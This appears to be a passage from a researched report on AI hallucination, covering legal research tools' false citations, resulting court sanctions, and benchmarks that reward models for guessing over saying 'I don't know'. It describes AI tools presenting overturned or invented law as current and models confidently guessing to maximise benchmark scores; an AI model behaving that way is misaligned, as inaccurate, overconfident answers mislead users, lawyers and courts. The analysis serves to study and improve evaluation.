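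The researchers called an answer accurate if its statements were true and its main claims cited valid sources. An answer was incomplete if the tool declined to answer, missed the point or gave no sources. It was hallucinated if it contained anything false or cited a source that did not support the claim. For example, the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage, but an answer that cited *Miranda v. Arizona* for this would count as hallucinated, because that case is about something else. The researchers graded every answer by hand. Another grader independently graded 48 of the answers and agreed with the researchers 85% of the time.

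The last column below is calculated from the others, leaving out the incomplete answers.

| | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, as a share of complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Lexis+ AI** | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| **Westlaw AI-Assisted Research** | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| **Ask Practical Law AI** | 20% | 62% | 17% | 45% |

The researchers also gave the test to GPT-4, the OpenAI model that AI-Assisted Research appeared to run on, without a legal database. It hallucinated more often than any of the three tools, so retrieval seems to help. But the researchers had told GPT-4 not to hedge unless absolutely necessary, which probably made it answer questions it might otherwise have declined. And when the two Thomson Reuters tools gave a direct answer, it was not significantly more trustworthy than a direct answer from GPT-4.

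Ask Practical Law AI shows how a system can lose accurate answers by declining the wrong questions. It hallucinated on no more questions than Lexis+ AI did, but it gave fewer than a third as many accurate answers. Declining the right questions should make the remaining answers more reliable, but nearly half of this tool's were wrong or wrongly sourced. The likely reason is its small library. A system that declines when it finds no guide on the subject can still misinterpret the guides it does find.

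Westlaw's tool made a different kind of mistake. Errors of reasoning contributed to 61% of its hallucinations, compared with 28% for Lexis+ AI, whose most common problem was retrieving poor sources. In several cases, Westlaw's tool found the right case and reported the opposite of its holding. It also wrote longer answers, averaging 350 words to Lexis+ AI's 219, and a longer answer has more chances to include something false. Length explains only part of the gap, though. If errors were spread evenly through the text, a Lexis+ AI answer of 350 words would contain a hallucination with probability

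$$1 - (1 - 0.21)^{350/219} \approx 0.31$$

which is still well below Westlaw's 0.44.

One safeguard may have hidden errors. Westlaw puts a red flag on cases that are no longer good law, and its AI tool never cited a flagged case in the sample. But it sometimes repeated a rule from an overruled case without a citation. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the system wrote its text first and then added citations, leaving out flagged cases. Without a citation, readers had no link to follow for the statements most likely to be false.

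### A real case that says the opposite

An answer from Lexis+ AI about searching cars shows how hard these errors are to spot. It said that if a driver cannot produce identification, the police may make a limited search of places in the car where a wallet might be hidden. It attributed this rule to a California case, *Arturo D.*, and linked to another, *People v. Lopez*. Both cases are real, and *Lopez* discusses *Arturo D.*, but the answer is wrong because the court in *Lopez* overturned that rule.

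A RAG system could produce this error because an opinion that overturns a rule has to describe the rule, so it contains passages that closely match a question about it. A model that receives such a passage without the court's conclusion, or fails to connect the two, will present the old rule as current law and cite the opinion that overturned it.

The mistake could be serious for a defence lawyer in California, because a client whose car the police searched under the old rule may have grounds to challenge the evidence. The usual quick checks would not catch it, because the link works, the case exists, and searching its text for the older case's name turns up what appears to be a discussion of the rule. The lawyer has to read enough of *Lopez* to learn what the court decided. Magesh and colleagues consider such errors potentially more dangerous than an invented case, which anyone can detect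 by searching for it.

### The vendors' replies and the second test

LexisNexis released a second version of its tool after the researchers had finished testing the first, and restated its claim: "our promise is not perfection, but that all linked legal citations are hallucination-free". This is an honest description of what a link check can do. With it, the company also conceded that the answer around the link may be wrong, which a lawyer reading the original advertisement could easily have missed.

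The dispute with Thomson Reuters was about which product the researchers had tested. The first version of the study, released in May 2024, covered only Ask Practical Law AI. Critics reasonably objected that this was the wrong tool, since a library of practice guides shouldn't be expected to show who wrote a particular opinion. But Magesh and colleagues had asked Thomson Reuters three times for access to AI-Assisted Research, and the company had refused.

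Thomson Reuters granted access after the first results came out, and between 23 and 27 May the researchers put the same questions to AI-Assisted Research, the proper product for the test. It gave accurate answers about twice as often as the company's product they had tested first, but it also hallucinated about twice as often, which made the company's promise look less credible.

A better objection is that the questions were harder than a lawyer's daily work. Magesh and colleagues agree that their figures do not estimate how often the tools fail in ordinary use, which only the companies have the data to measure. But they were testing the sellers' claim that RAG had solved hallucination, and hard questions are a fair test of that claim. Hallucination rates were also high on the general research questions, which are the closest to everyday use.

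### Newer tests

The products in the Stanford study are now old. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) notes that the study covered neither LexisNexis's Protégé, released in January 2025, nor the version of CoCounsel that Thomson Reuters released that August. People still quote its figures for lack of better ones. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (June 2026), for example, gave 17% to 33% as the hallucination rate for legal research systems in general.

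In October 2025, Vals AI, a company that tests AI products, published a comparison of AI tools and lawyers on 200 American legal research questions. According to LawSites' *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025), three specialist tools (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) and ChatGPT scored within four points of one another and above a group of lawyers working without AI. This is the best evidence that AI tools can do legal research well, because it compares them with what a client would otherwise get. It also suggests that by 2025 a specialist tool was not necessarily much better than a general chatbot.

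Neither LexisNexis nor Thomson Reuters appears in those results. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* remarked that all the market leaders were missing, and Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reported that at least one major vendor had taken part and then asked Vals not to publish its results. In an earlier Vals test of other legal tasks, Thomson Reuters let Vals score CoCounsel, but LexisNexis withdrew Lexis+ AI from the published sections, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Publishes Results of First Legal AI Benchmark Study* (2025). If firms with good results have a reason to publish them, a withdrawal suggests poor results, but only weakly, because a market leader has more to lose than a start-up from a bad result and less to gain from a good one.

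The newest independent test that includes both leaders is *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, March 2026). It evaluated the feature that each company sells for comparing the laws of all 50 states, using 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance. The answers came from a survey that government lawyers spend over six months compiling each year. Lexis+ AI was right on 64% of the questions and Westlaw AI on 58%. An ordinary RAG system from earlier research was right on 66%, and STARA, a research tool that some of the same researchers helped build, on 83%.

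Afane and colleagues give 50% as the score for answering yes every time. Against that baseline, Lexis+ AI has a skill of 1 − 36/50, or 0.28, and Westlaw AI has 0.16. These figures may be too high. Westlaw AI wrongly answered yes 596 times, and about half of its yes answers were right, so it must have correctly answered yes about 600 times. Those were 91% of the questions whose right answer was yes, so there were roughly 655 such questions, or 40% of the total. If so, a tool that always answered no would have been right about 60% of the time, slightly more often than Westlaw AI and not much less often than Lexis+ AI.

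Westlaw AI tends to list too many states, and Lexis+ AI too few. When asked which states offer an alternative way to calculate whether a worker has earned enough to qualify for benefits, Westlaw AI named 49 and Lexis+ AI named 19. The government survey listed 38. Across the whole test, Lexis+ AI found only 29% of the provisions it should have. Leaving out a state is worse than declining to answer, because a lawyer who doesn't see the state on the list will assume it has no such law. Lexis+ AI also changed half of its answers when the researchers asked 24 of the questions again, three states at a time.

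Some of the apparent errors were omissions from the government's survey. Afane and colleagues checked the 181 provisions that STARA had found and the survey had not, and 135 existed, which raised STARA's accuracy to 92%. They did not check the commercial tools' answers as thoroughly, but for three sample questions, only 5 of Westlaw AI's 47 apparent false positives were correct. A full check would probably not have changed its poor result. The test still deserves some suspicion because the makers of the winning tool helped build it, and Daniel Ho of Stanford worked on both this study and the earlier one.

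This test only partly replaces the Stanford study. It shows that in about 2025 the leaders were still selling a research feature that performed poorly on at least one subject. It does not measure how often their tools cite a case for something the case does not support, so it can't show whether the 17% and 33% rates have fallen. They probably have, given how much language models have improved, but progress on citations has been uneven. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) compared eight generations of ChatGPT models and found no consistent decline in hallucinated citations. GPT-5.1, from late 2025, produced them more often than the best GPT-4o model of mid-2024.

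Thomson Reuters has built its own benchmark. *When Legal AI Is Evaluated Like Legal Work, the Results Change* (Alexander, 2026) describes experienced attorneys reviewing CoCounsel's work on 50 complex tasks. Alexander is the company's vice-president for CoCounsel's reliability, so the seller chose the tasks and set the standard for its own product. In the company's advertising, *Trusted legal AI tools to power research, drafting, and analysis* (Ju) still calls CoCounsel "Fiduciary-Grade AI" on which a legal team can stake its reputation.

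### When no case supports the claim

A lawyer often wants a case that supports an argument when no such case exists, and a good research tool should then report that it found nothing. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) tested in October whether a model would do this. Each question showed a passage from a court opinion with the description of a cited case removed, and the model had to choose the right description from five. In 1,670 of the 5,314 questions, Demir replaced the right description with one from a different case and made "none of these" the correct choice.

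Six general language models chose a wrong description in 38% to 86% of those 1,670 questions. These were mostly cheap, fast models with no legal database, so the figures don't apply to Westlaw or Lexis. Demir also tried four "decision models", a type introduced in September 2026 that gives a probability for each option instead of writing text. The most cautious of them, Jev, chose a wrong description 30% of the time, but it also abstained on 26% of the questions that did have a right answer.

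Combining two models worked better than using a very cautious one. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash alone picked a wrong case description on 18.4% of all questions. When Demir accepted its answer only if a decision model agreed, that fell to 9.4%, while the share of questions sent to a person unnecessarily rose from 3.0% to 12.7%. For every 1,000 questions, the second model prevents 90 wrong citations but adds 97 unnecessary lookups. That tradeoff is worthwhile if a wrong citation is even slightly worse than a lookup, and in court it is far worse. The second model added only about 1% to the cost, so expense is a poor reason to leave out such a check.

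### Who pays for a false citation

Damien Charlotin, a researcher and law lecturer in Paris, keeps a public database of court matters involving AI hallucinations. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported that it contained 712 decisions worldwide at the end of December 2025, about 90% of them from that year. By 19 October 2026, it listed 2,203 matters, 1,264 of them from 2026, according to Demir. In 933 of the 2,203 matters (42%), someone had cited a real source for a claim it does not support.

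We can't calculate an error rate from the count, because nobody knows how many filings people prepare with AI. Some of the growth must come from wider use and from judges who now know what to look for. Most of the reported cases involve general chatbots, as Afane and colleagues note, and the database includes people who represent themselves. But judges have begun to mention specialist tools in their opinions too.

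The clearest example is *United States v. Farris*, which the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, decided on 3 April 2026. The court had appointed a Kentucky lawyer to appeal a drug offender's sentence. The judges grew suspicious partly because the file containing the main brief was named "CoCounsel Skill Results". Three quotations in the briefs were invented, although every cited source was real. According to the main brief, the court had reversed a longer sentence on similar facts in an earlier case, *United States v. Washington*, when it had upheld that sentence.

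The lawyer admitted that a staff member had uploaded documents to CoCounsel to produce a first draft, which he then worked on for six hours without properly checking the citations. He had practised for 40 years without being disciplined. The court refused to pay him for the appeal, removed him from the case and referred him for possible disciplinary proceedings. His client had to wait for a new lawyer to file new briefs. The opinion contains no penalty or order against Thomson Reuters.

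The Sixth Circuit rejected two excuses that a lawyer might draw from the vendors' marketing. It said that citing real cases does not absolve a lawyer whose quotations are false. It also said, citing the Stanford study, that the duty to understand a tool's risks applies "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers". Six months later, a federal court in New York dealt with a similar problem in *Mercante v. Tarzia*. Demir reports that the person who wrote several filings in that case admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

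Other penalties have been heavier. In March 2026, the same appeals court sanctioned two lawyers in *Whiting v. City of Athens*. One of their briefs relied on a case called *Berg v. Knox County*, but LawSites' *Sixth Circuit Slaps Steep Sanctions on Two Lawyers for Fake Citations* (2026) reports that the only trace of such a decision on Westlaw was in the same client's briefs. In November, the Supreme Court of Ohio indefinitely suspended a Cleveland lawyer who had been dishonest about four cases invented by AI, according to Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026). The suspension was also for neglecting clients and making other false statements to courts.

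Lawyers' duty to check their citations is older than AI. The American Bar Association's model rules, which most states have adopted in some form, require lawyers to be competent, to supervise assistants who are not lawyers, and to be candid with the court. In *Noland v. Land of the Free*, a California appeals court said in 2025 that lawyers must read and verify every authority they cite, whatever its source. Judges differ more about punishment than about the duty itself, as the law firm Kegler Brown observed when it compared *Farris* with a decision another federal appeals court had issued four days earlier. California's state bar has proposed adding the duty to verify citations to its rule on candour, and Texas has proposed that anyone who signs a filing vouches by doing so that its citations and quotations are not fabricated.

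Under these rules, a lawyer who reads every cited case loses much of the time the tool was supposed to save, and one who doesn't takes a risk of unknown size, because the sellers publish too little about when their tools fail. In *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), a public defender who had used the Westlaw and Lexis tools said that they write reasonable-sounding text but often cite cases that do not support the principles attached to them.

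### The vendor's incentive

In the launch game described earlier, a firm holds back an unreliable feature if errors cost it enough. Court sanctions are large, but they fall on the customer. Suppose a false citation costs a lawyer $10,000, and one in fifty lawyers who suffer this cancels a $5,000 subscription. The seller then expects to lose $100 per sanctioned error, a hundredth of the lawyer's loss. These numbers are invented, but the gap will be similar whenever the seller loses only an occasional subscription. This fits the credence-goods experiments, in which liability kept sellers honest and reputation did little.

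Sanctions may even help the specialist sellers. Each story about a lawyer sanctioned for relying on ChatGPT gives other lawyers a reason to pay for a tool from a trusted publisher. Thomson Reuters used such stories to market Ask Practical Law AI: "We've all heard horror stories where generative AI just makes things up." As long as most of these stories involve general chatbots, stricter courts will increase demand for reassurance, which a seller can offer without publishing an error rate.

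The argument has limits. A published opinion that names CoCounsel is bad publicity that few chatbot errors attract, and a lawyer harmed by a tool's error can switch to a competitor. Magesh and colleagues note that customers and competitors may be able to sue sellers over misleading advertising, and American regulators have already acted against a company that sold an AI "lawyer". Courts also have a good reason to hold lawyers responsible, since lawyers are the last people who can stop a false citation before it reaches a judge. If courts excused them whenever a vendor's tool was at fault, they would check less.

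A duty to check does not give lawyers the information they need to choose a better tool. Large firms can partly make up for this by running their own tests. Paul Weiss, which has revenue of over $2 billion a year, tested a legal AI product called Harvey but published no results. A lawyer in a small Kentucky office has no such test to consult and must rely on the seller's claims.

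## Benchmarks that reward guessing over saying "I don't know"

The legal publishers kept most of their test results private, but companies that build general AI models advertise theirs. They usually release a new model with a table of its scores on benchmarks, the standard sets of questions or tasks that let outsiders compare it with its rivals. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) describes how one such table changed on launch day. Early copies of OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra gave hallucination rates of 4.2% for the new model and 12.2% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. About two hours later, the figures were 2% and 9.4%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that users could "make meaningful comparisons".

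Benchmark scores also matter long before launch, because developers use them to choose training data, designs and methods. Finished models therefore tend to do whatever the benchmarks reward. Most benchmarks reward right answers and give no credit for "I don't know". In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that this is why models still guess. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI, so this is partly an insider's account. They begin with an earlier stage of training, where benchmarks play no part.

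### Why error-free text still produces errors

In pretraining, a developer trains a model to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. A later stage, post-training, turns the model into an assistant. Kalai and colleagues prove that a well-trained model would make errors even if the pretraining text contained no falsehoods.

The proof compares writing statements with judging whether they are true. The judging task is to separate true statements from random errors in a set containing half of each. Any language model can be used to do this, because it gives every statement a probability. Statements with a probability above a certain cutoff count as true, and the rest count as false.

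Now suppose that 20% of the true statements fall below the cutoff, because the model found no pattern that would mark them out. True statements fill half the test, so these mistakes alone make the model wrong 10% of the time as a judge. Pretraining also tends to make a model calibrated, which here means that it writes statements from below the cutoff about as often as they occur in real text, or 20% of the time. But false statements vastly outnumber true ones down there, so nearly everything it writes from that region is false. As a writer, it is wrong about 20% of the time, twice its error rate as a judge. The general result is

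$$\text{error rate in writing} \ge 2 \times \text{error rate in judging} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

where |*V*| is the number of valid responses, |*E*| the number of possible errors, and δ the model's miscalibration at the cutoff. For a birthday, the valid responses are the right date and "I don't know", against 364 wrong dates, so the middle term is only about half a percentage point.

Models rarely misspell words because spelling follows patterns they can learn, but birthdays follow no such pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, the pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning comes from Alan Turing, who estimated the chance of meeting something new from the share of things seen only once so far. Many birthdays that appear once imply many others that never appear. Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3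 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

This result applies only to models straight after pretraining. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program would never hallucinate if it looked up answers in a fixed database and otherwise replied "I don't know". Post-training could make a model behave more like that program, and it does remove some errors. The rest of their argument is about why it doesn't remove more.

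### Why a guess beats a blank

Under right-or-wrong grading, a correct answer earns 1 point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0. If a model has a chance *p* of being right, its expected score for guessing is *p*, which is never below the 0 it gets for abstaining. A model that guesses 1,000 unknown birthdays will get about three right and 997 wrong, and will score about three points more than if it had abstained.

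OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary of the research for general readers, gives a real example from SimpleQA, the set of difficult factual questions that Oumi later used to test Google's search summaries. The first three columns below are OpenAI's figures per 100 questions. The last two show what each model would have scored with 1 or 3 points deducted for each wrong answer.

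| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Wrong costs 1 | Wrong costs 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **o4-mini** | 24 | 75 | 1 | −51 | −201 |
| **GPT-5-thinking-mini** | 22 | 26 | 52 | −4 | −56 |
| **Always declines** | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

o4-mini scores two points higher than the newer model on plain accuracy. Out of every 100 questions, it attempted 51 more and got only two more right. Deducting more than about 0.04 points per wrong answer would put the newer model ahead, but if each wrong answer lost a full point, both models would score lower than one that answered nothing.

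A developer competing on plain accuracy faces something like the launch game. If only its model declines questions it is unsure of, that model drops down the leaderboard, but the rankings might hardly change if every model did the same.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* surveys ten benchmarks from influential leaderboards, as they stood in June 2025. Nine graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". They included GPQA (graduate-level science questions), SWE-bench (software repairs) and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE, 2,500 expert questions). The exception was WildBench, in which an AI model scores replies to real users out of 10. Even there, "I don't know" might earn only 3 or 4 for failing to help, while a fair reply with factual errors could earn 5 or 6.

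Ten benchmarks is a small sample, and it leaves out tests that reward abstention. One collection that supplied half of the ten also contains a bias test that does so. For example, when a model is asked which of two people seen fleeing a bombing planted the bomb, the correct answer is that nobody can tell. Still, the ten were the right kind of benchmark to survey, because developers advertise their headline scores on such benchmarks. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, included results for GPQA, SWE-bench and HLE.

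HLE also measures calibration, but this doesn't solve the problem. A model that answered every question wrongly and stated 0% confidence each time would be perfectly calibrated, yet its users would get only false answers.

### Charging for wrong answers

Kalai and colleagues propose that a test should set a confidence threshold, *t*, and tell the model what it is. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. The expected score for answering is then

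$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*. At a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer costs 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 paper misprints this as 2.) The expected score becomes *p* − 3(1 − *p*), or 4*p* − 3. A model that is 90% sure should answer, since it expects to gain 0.6 points, while one that is 60% sure expects to lose 0.6 and should abstain. A threshold of 50% makes the cost 1 point, and 90% makes it 9.

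Some exams have long penalized wrong answers, including India's engineering and medical entrance exams and, formerly, the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues add that the question itself should state the penalty and that existing benchmarks should adopt this rule, since a separate hallucination test has little effect against the hundreds of accuracy tests that reward guessing. Stating the penalty matters because people can reasonably disagree about how bad an error is. If the penalty is hidden, a cautious model will score best at one setting and a model that guesses more at another. If it is stated, a model can adapt to it, and the same model could then be best at every setting.

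*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026, the version published in *Nature*) tested how a simple safeguard fares under grading. Each model answered each SimpleQA question twice and checked whether the answers agreed. If they did, it gave the first answer; otherwise, it abstained. The table gives results per 100 questions without and with the safeguard. The numbers of wrong answers are calculated from the published scores.

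| | Right, without → with | Wrong, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| **Gemini 3 Pro** | 71 → 61 | 28 → 9 |
| **GPT-5** | 49 → 42 | 44 → 14 |
| **Grok 4** | 49 → 36 | 47 → 15 |
| **Claude Opus 4.5** | 37 → 34 | 30 → 20 |

The safeguard removed between a third and more than two thirds of the wrong answers, but it also lowered every model's accuracy. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it for all four models. With a penalty of 1 point per error, all four scored higher when they used the safeguard.

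Telling the models about the penalty helped even without the safeguard. With a 1-point penalty, GPT-5's score rose from 0.05 to 0.18 per question, and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. But the models did not adjust nearly enough when the stated penalty was 3 or 9 points. All four scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering.

Kalai and colleagues also report that the safeguard no longer lowered plain accuracy once the rule was stated. This finding is less impressive than it sounds because, when errors carried no penalty, they told the model to follow a different procedure, in which it chose the better of its two answers and never abstained.

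### Objections to the theory

One objection concerns what counts as false. *Innovation* (2026) examines an earlier framework by Kalai and Vempala, in which a fact is a statement that the source documents could contain. By that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement absent from Wikipedia, even a true one. The 2025 theory largely avoids this problem by starting with separate sets of valid and erroneous responses. It still classifies every response as one or the other, which works better for an answer giving someone's birthday than for a two-page biography with one wrong date. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their categories ignore how serious an error is, and that a model can also hedge or ask a question.

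More importantly, the mathematics does not show that benchmark scores caused today's models to guess. Guessing trivially maximises a score that never penalises it, but Kalai and colleagues did not train the same model under two grading rules to test the effect. Their statement that developers optimise for these scores has some credibility because most of them worked at OpenAI, although the company also has an interest in tracing its models' errors to the whole industry's tests. OpenAI's own conduct only partly fits the theory. It released GPT-5-thinking-mini, which declined half of the SimpleQA questions and scored slightly below an older model on accuracy, so the company could evidently accept a lower score in return for far fewer errors.

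Opinions differ on which tests should penalise errors. Kalai and colleagues would include SWE-bench, where a model proposes repairs to software. Artificial Analysis (2025) takes a narrower view. It holds that models should never make up facts, but that attempts which might not work can be useful in tasks such as coding. A failed repair does little harm if an automatic check catches it at once, but if nobody catches it, the case for a penalty is as strong as for a false fact.

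Real users also rarely state a confidence threshold, and Kalai and colleagues concede that questions without one are closer to actual use. A good score under their system would therefore show that a model can follow a stated threshold, but not that it chooses a sensible one unprompted. Another critic, Wei Xing, objects that users would stop using a chatbot that often declined to answer, which is a claim about customers rather than grading.

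### What a penalty does to the rankings

Artificial Analysis launched AA-Omniscience in November 2025, two months after the first Kalai paper, to counter the same incentive. Its main score is the number of right answers minus wrong answers per 100 questions. Partly correct answers and abstentions count as zero. In Kalai and colleagues' terms, the penalty is 1 point and the confidence threshold is 50%. However, the models receive only a general instruction to abstain when unsure.

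The test's hallucination rate covers only the questions a model did not get fully right, so multiplying the rate by the number of those questions per 100 gives the model's wrong answers per 100. According to Jackson and colleagues, GPT-5 at high effort had 39% accuracy and a hallucination rate of 81% at launch. It therefore gave about 0.81 × 61 = 49 wrong answers per 100 questions, for a net score of about 39 − 49 = −10. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a smaller model, got only 16% right, but its hallucination rate of 26% meant about 22 wrong answers and a net score of about −6, which put it ahead of GPT-5. Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest net score, 4.8, and a program that declined every question would have come fourth out of 36 models.

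A 1-point penalty still lets a knowledgeable model guess often. Google's Gemini 3 Pro appeared within days and took first place with a score of 13. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* attributed the lead to its accuracy, which was 14 points higher than any earlier model's. Its hallucination rate was 88%, compared with 48% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to *Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro boast best-in-class multimodal reasoning*.

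By autumn 2026 the leading companies' rates differed widely. The Gemini rates below come from Artificial Analysis' page for the current edition of the test, and the other two come from its October and November reports on new models. The effort setting controls how much computation a model uses for an answer.

| Model | Developer | Effort | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-6.2 Astra** | OpenAI | Maximum | 59% |
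| **Claude Opus 5.5** | Anthropic | Maximum | 50% |
| **Gemini 4 Carbon** | Google | High | 11% |
| **Gemini 4 Argon** | Google | High | 4% |

The table uses net scores to work out how the top three models on the penalised ranking answered 100 questions. The last column applies the 3-point penalty that goes with a 75% threshold. Figures are rounded.

| | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Wrong costs 1 | Wrong costs 3 |
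|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Fable 5.1 (maximum)** | 68 | 22 | 10 | 46 | 2 |
| **Claude Opus 5.5 (maximum)** | 65 | 17 | 17 | 48 | 13 |
| **Gemini 4 Carbon (high)** | 59 | 5 | 37 | 54 | 45 |

Fable ranks first of the three on plain accuracy and Carbon last, but a 1-point penalty for errors reverses the order. With a 3-point penalty, Carbon's narrow lead becomes very large. The last column is a little unfair to the two Claude models, because nobody told them that errors would be penalized so heavily. They might have declined more questions had they known, but the *Nature* experiment suggests they still would not have declined enough.

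The hallucination rate is misleading if read alone. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate in the table, at 4%, but isn't among the top three on the penalised score, so its net score can be no higher than 46. Together, these figures mean it got fewer than half of the questions right and declined, or only partly answered, about half or more. In an earlier snapshot of the rankings, Artificial Analysis listed the lowest rate as 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a model so small that it presumably could answer few questions and declined most of them, which makes it an unlikely choice for a user who wants answers.

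Hallucination rates from different tests are not comparable either, and a buyer learns very little from a rate without knowing how it was defined. OpenAI's launch post put GPT-6 Astra's rate at 2%, but Artificial Analysis (2026) measured 51% for the same model at maximum effort. The 51% figure is so high partly because the test, AA-Omniscience, uses very hard questions and leaves every right answer out of the calculation.

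### Choice or compulsion

Competition does not seem to force developers to build models that guess, since Google sells one with a hallucination rate of 11% in the same market and season as rivals with rates of 50% and 59%. Google's rate also fell quickly. Gemini 3 Pro, which came less than a year before Gemini 4 Carbon, had a rate of 88%. Gemini 4 Carbon also scored higher on accuracy, even though Artificial Analysis had made the test harder by removing questions that most models already answered correctly. That change is unlikely to explain much of the fall, because the hallucination rate excludes correct answers.

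OpenAI's rate also fell, from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, both at maximum effort, while accuracy rose by 4 points. So developers do not always have to give up knowledge for restraint when they build a new model. Once a model is built, however, getting it to decline more questions will always lose some correct answers that it would have reached through luck or partial knowledge.

The spread doesn't prove that the remaining guesses are deliberate. Recognising doubt is a skill, and Google may have become better at it. The four models in the *Nature* experiment kept answering too often even when the instructions spelled out a heavy penalty, which looks more like a result of inaccurate confidence estimates than the result of a commercial strategy. But developers can compensate for this, for example by asking a model the same question twice and comparing the answers. That requires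 no new science, though it uses more computation and loses some right answers. A company that leaves out such a check has made a choice, even if the model itself can't do better.

Competition may also push companies in different directions. Anthropic's models were among the more restrained at the end of 2025. By the following autumn, Claude Fable 5.1 led the accuracy ranking with a hallucination rate of about 69%, calculated from the table above. Anthropic may have accepted more guessing to win on accuracy, or it may have focused on teaching the model more facts. Its published scores fit both explanations. Models can also improve while their hallucination rates stay steady. Claude 4.1 Opus and Opus 5.5 had almost the same rate, but the former gave about 31 wrong answers per 100 questions and the latter gave 17 on a harder set.

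A company can therefore stay in business without its models guessing at the highest rates. Competition may still have an effect, and Google may or may not have gained customers because its models guessed less.

### What has changed in the grading

Hallucination benchmarks have gained some traction since Kalai and colleagues first made their proposal and quoted Stanford's AI Index report that such benchmarks "have struggled to gain traction within the AI community". OpenAI now includes a hallucination rate in its launch announcements. *Jais 3* (2026), which describes a family of models specialising in Arabic, cites Kalai's argument and reports a model's knowledge separately from its behaviour when it lacks the answer. In those cases, all six Jais models mostly admitted ignorance, while two of the three leading models tested for comparison almost always guessed.

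The clearest change to a prominent ranking is in Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks into one score. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reported that version 4.0 dropped three tests that the best models had largely mastered and added new ones, including AA-Omniscience, which tests whether models can recall facts without guessing. Artificial Analysis' current *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives AA-Omniscience accuracy a weight of 10% and one minus the hallucination rate a weight of 5%.

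Those weights penalize guessing more than they appear to. A model that gets 65 of 100 questions right, gets 18 wrong and declines 17 earns 6.5 index points for accuracy and 5 × (1 − 18/35) = 2.4 for restraint, for a total of 8.9. If it also declined ten questions on which it had an even chance, it would lose five right answers and five wrong ones, and its total would rise to 6.0 + 5 × (1 − 13/40) = 9.4. Guessing at even odds therefore lowers its score in this part of the index. The effect on the whole index is modest, though. A model that cut its hallucination rate from 59% to 4% without losing accuracy would gain 2.75 points, while GPT-6 Astra's lead over its predecessor in September was 6.

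Most of the older grading is still in use. HLE now has a refined edition of 1,000 questions, HLE-Diamond, but Artificial Analysis still marks each answer right or wrong after a single attempt. HLE-Diamond makes up 10% of the same index, twice the weight of the hallucination rate, so a model can still gain by guessing on it.

Harvey LAB-AA v1.1, a legal benchmark that Artificial Analysis built with the legal AI company Harvey, checks each finished document against its sources. A document that contains a material hallucination gets no credit, even if it meets every other requirement. Declining the whole task also earns nothing, so the rule doesn't give abstention the reward that Kalai and colleagues propose. But it does discourage doubtful citations, because a model that could have earned full marks without one risks losing them all by including it.

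## Experiments on whether people reward confident answers

AI developers want to attract users as well as score highly on benchmarks. If people preferred a chatbot that admitted ignorance to one that guessed, a company could accept a lower accuracy score and still gain customers. Researchers can learn little about this preference from product launches, because nobody can rerun a launch without the competitor or with a more modest product. In a laboratory, they can give some sellers rivals and others none, or show some users refusals where others see false answers.

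### Advisers with and without rivals

Radzevick and Moore (2011), in *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)*, reported three studies of people who sold advice. In the first, advisers competed for customers. In the second, each adviser had one customer and no rivals. Advisers were overconfident in both studies, and their overconfidence helped them sell, but competition made them more overconfident.

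Moore described what appears to be the same work at a conference in 2009. Volunteers guessed the weights of people in photographs and earned cash for correct guesses. According to a New Scientist report quoted in Neuroscience Marketing's *Convince with Confidence*, the game had eight rounds, and in each one the guesser bought advice from one of four other volunteers. Guessers could see how confident each adviser was, but not which weight the adviser favoured. Advisers stated their confidence by spreading percentages over weight ranges. In Ariely's example, an adviser puts 70% on 170 to 179 pounds and smaller percentages on other ranges.

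The more confident advisers found more buyers from the start, and advisers' answers became more precise as the game went on. This increase disappeared when guessers only had to decide whether to buy from a single adviser.

Rivals would make a difference because an adviser can take their customers by exaggerating. Suppose four advisers each have a 40% chance of picking the right range and all admit it. Each gets a quarter of the sales. If one claims 70%, that adviser takes most of the customers, and the others have to make similar claims to win them back. Once all four claim 70%, each has a quarter of the sales again. The advice is no better than before, but buyers can no longer tell how far to trust it. As in the launch game, nobody gains when everyone exaggerates, but an adviser who stopped alone would lose customers.

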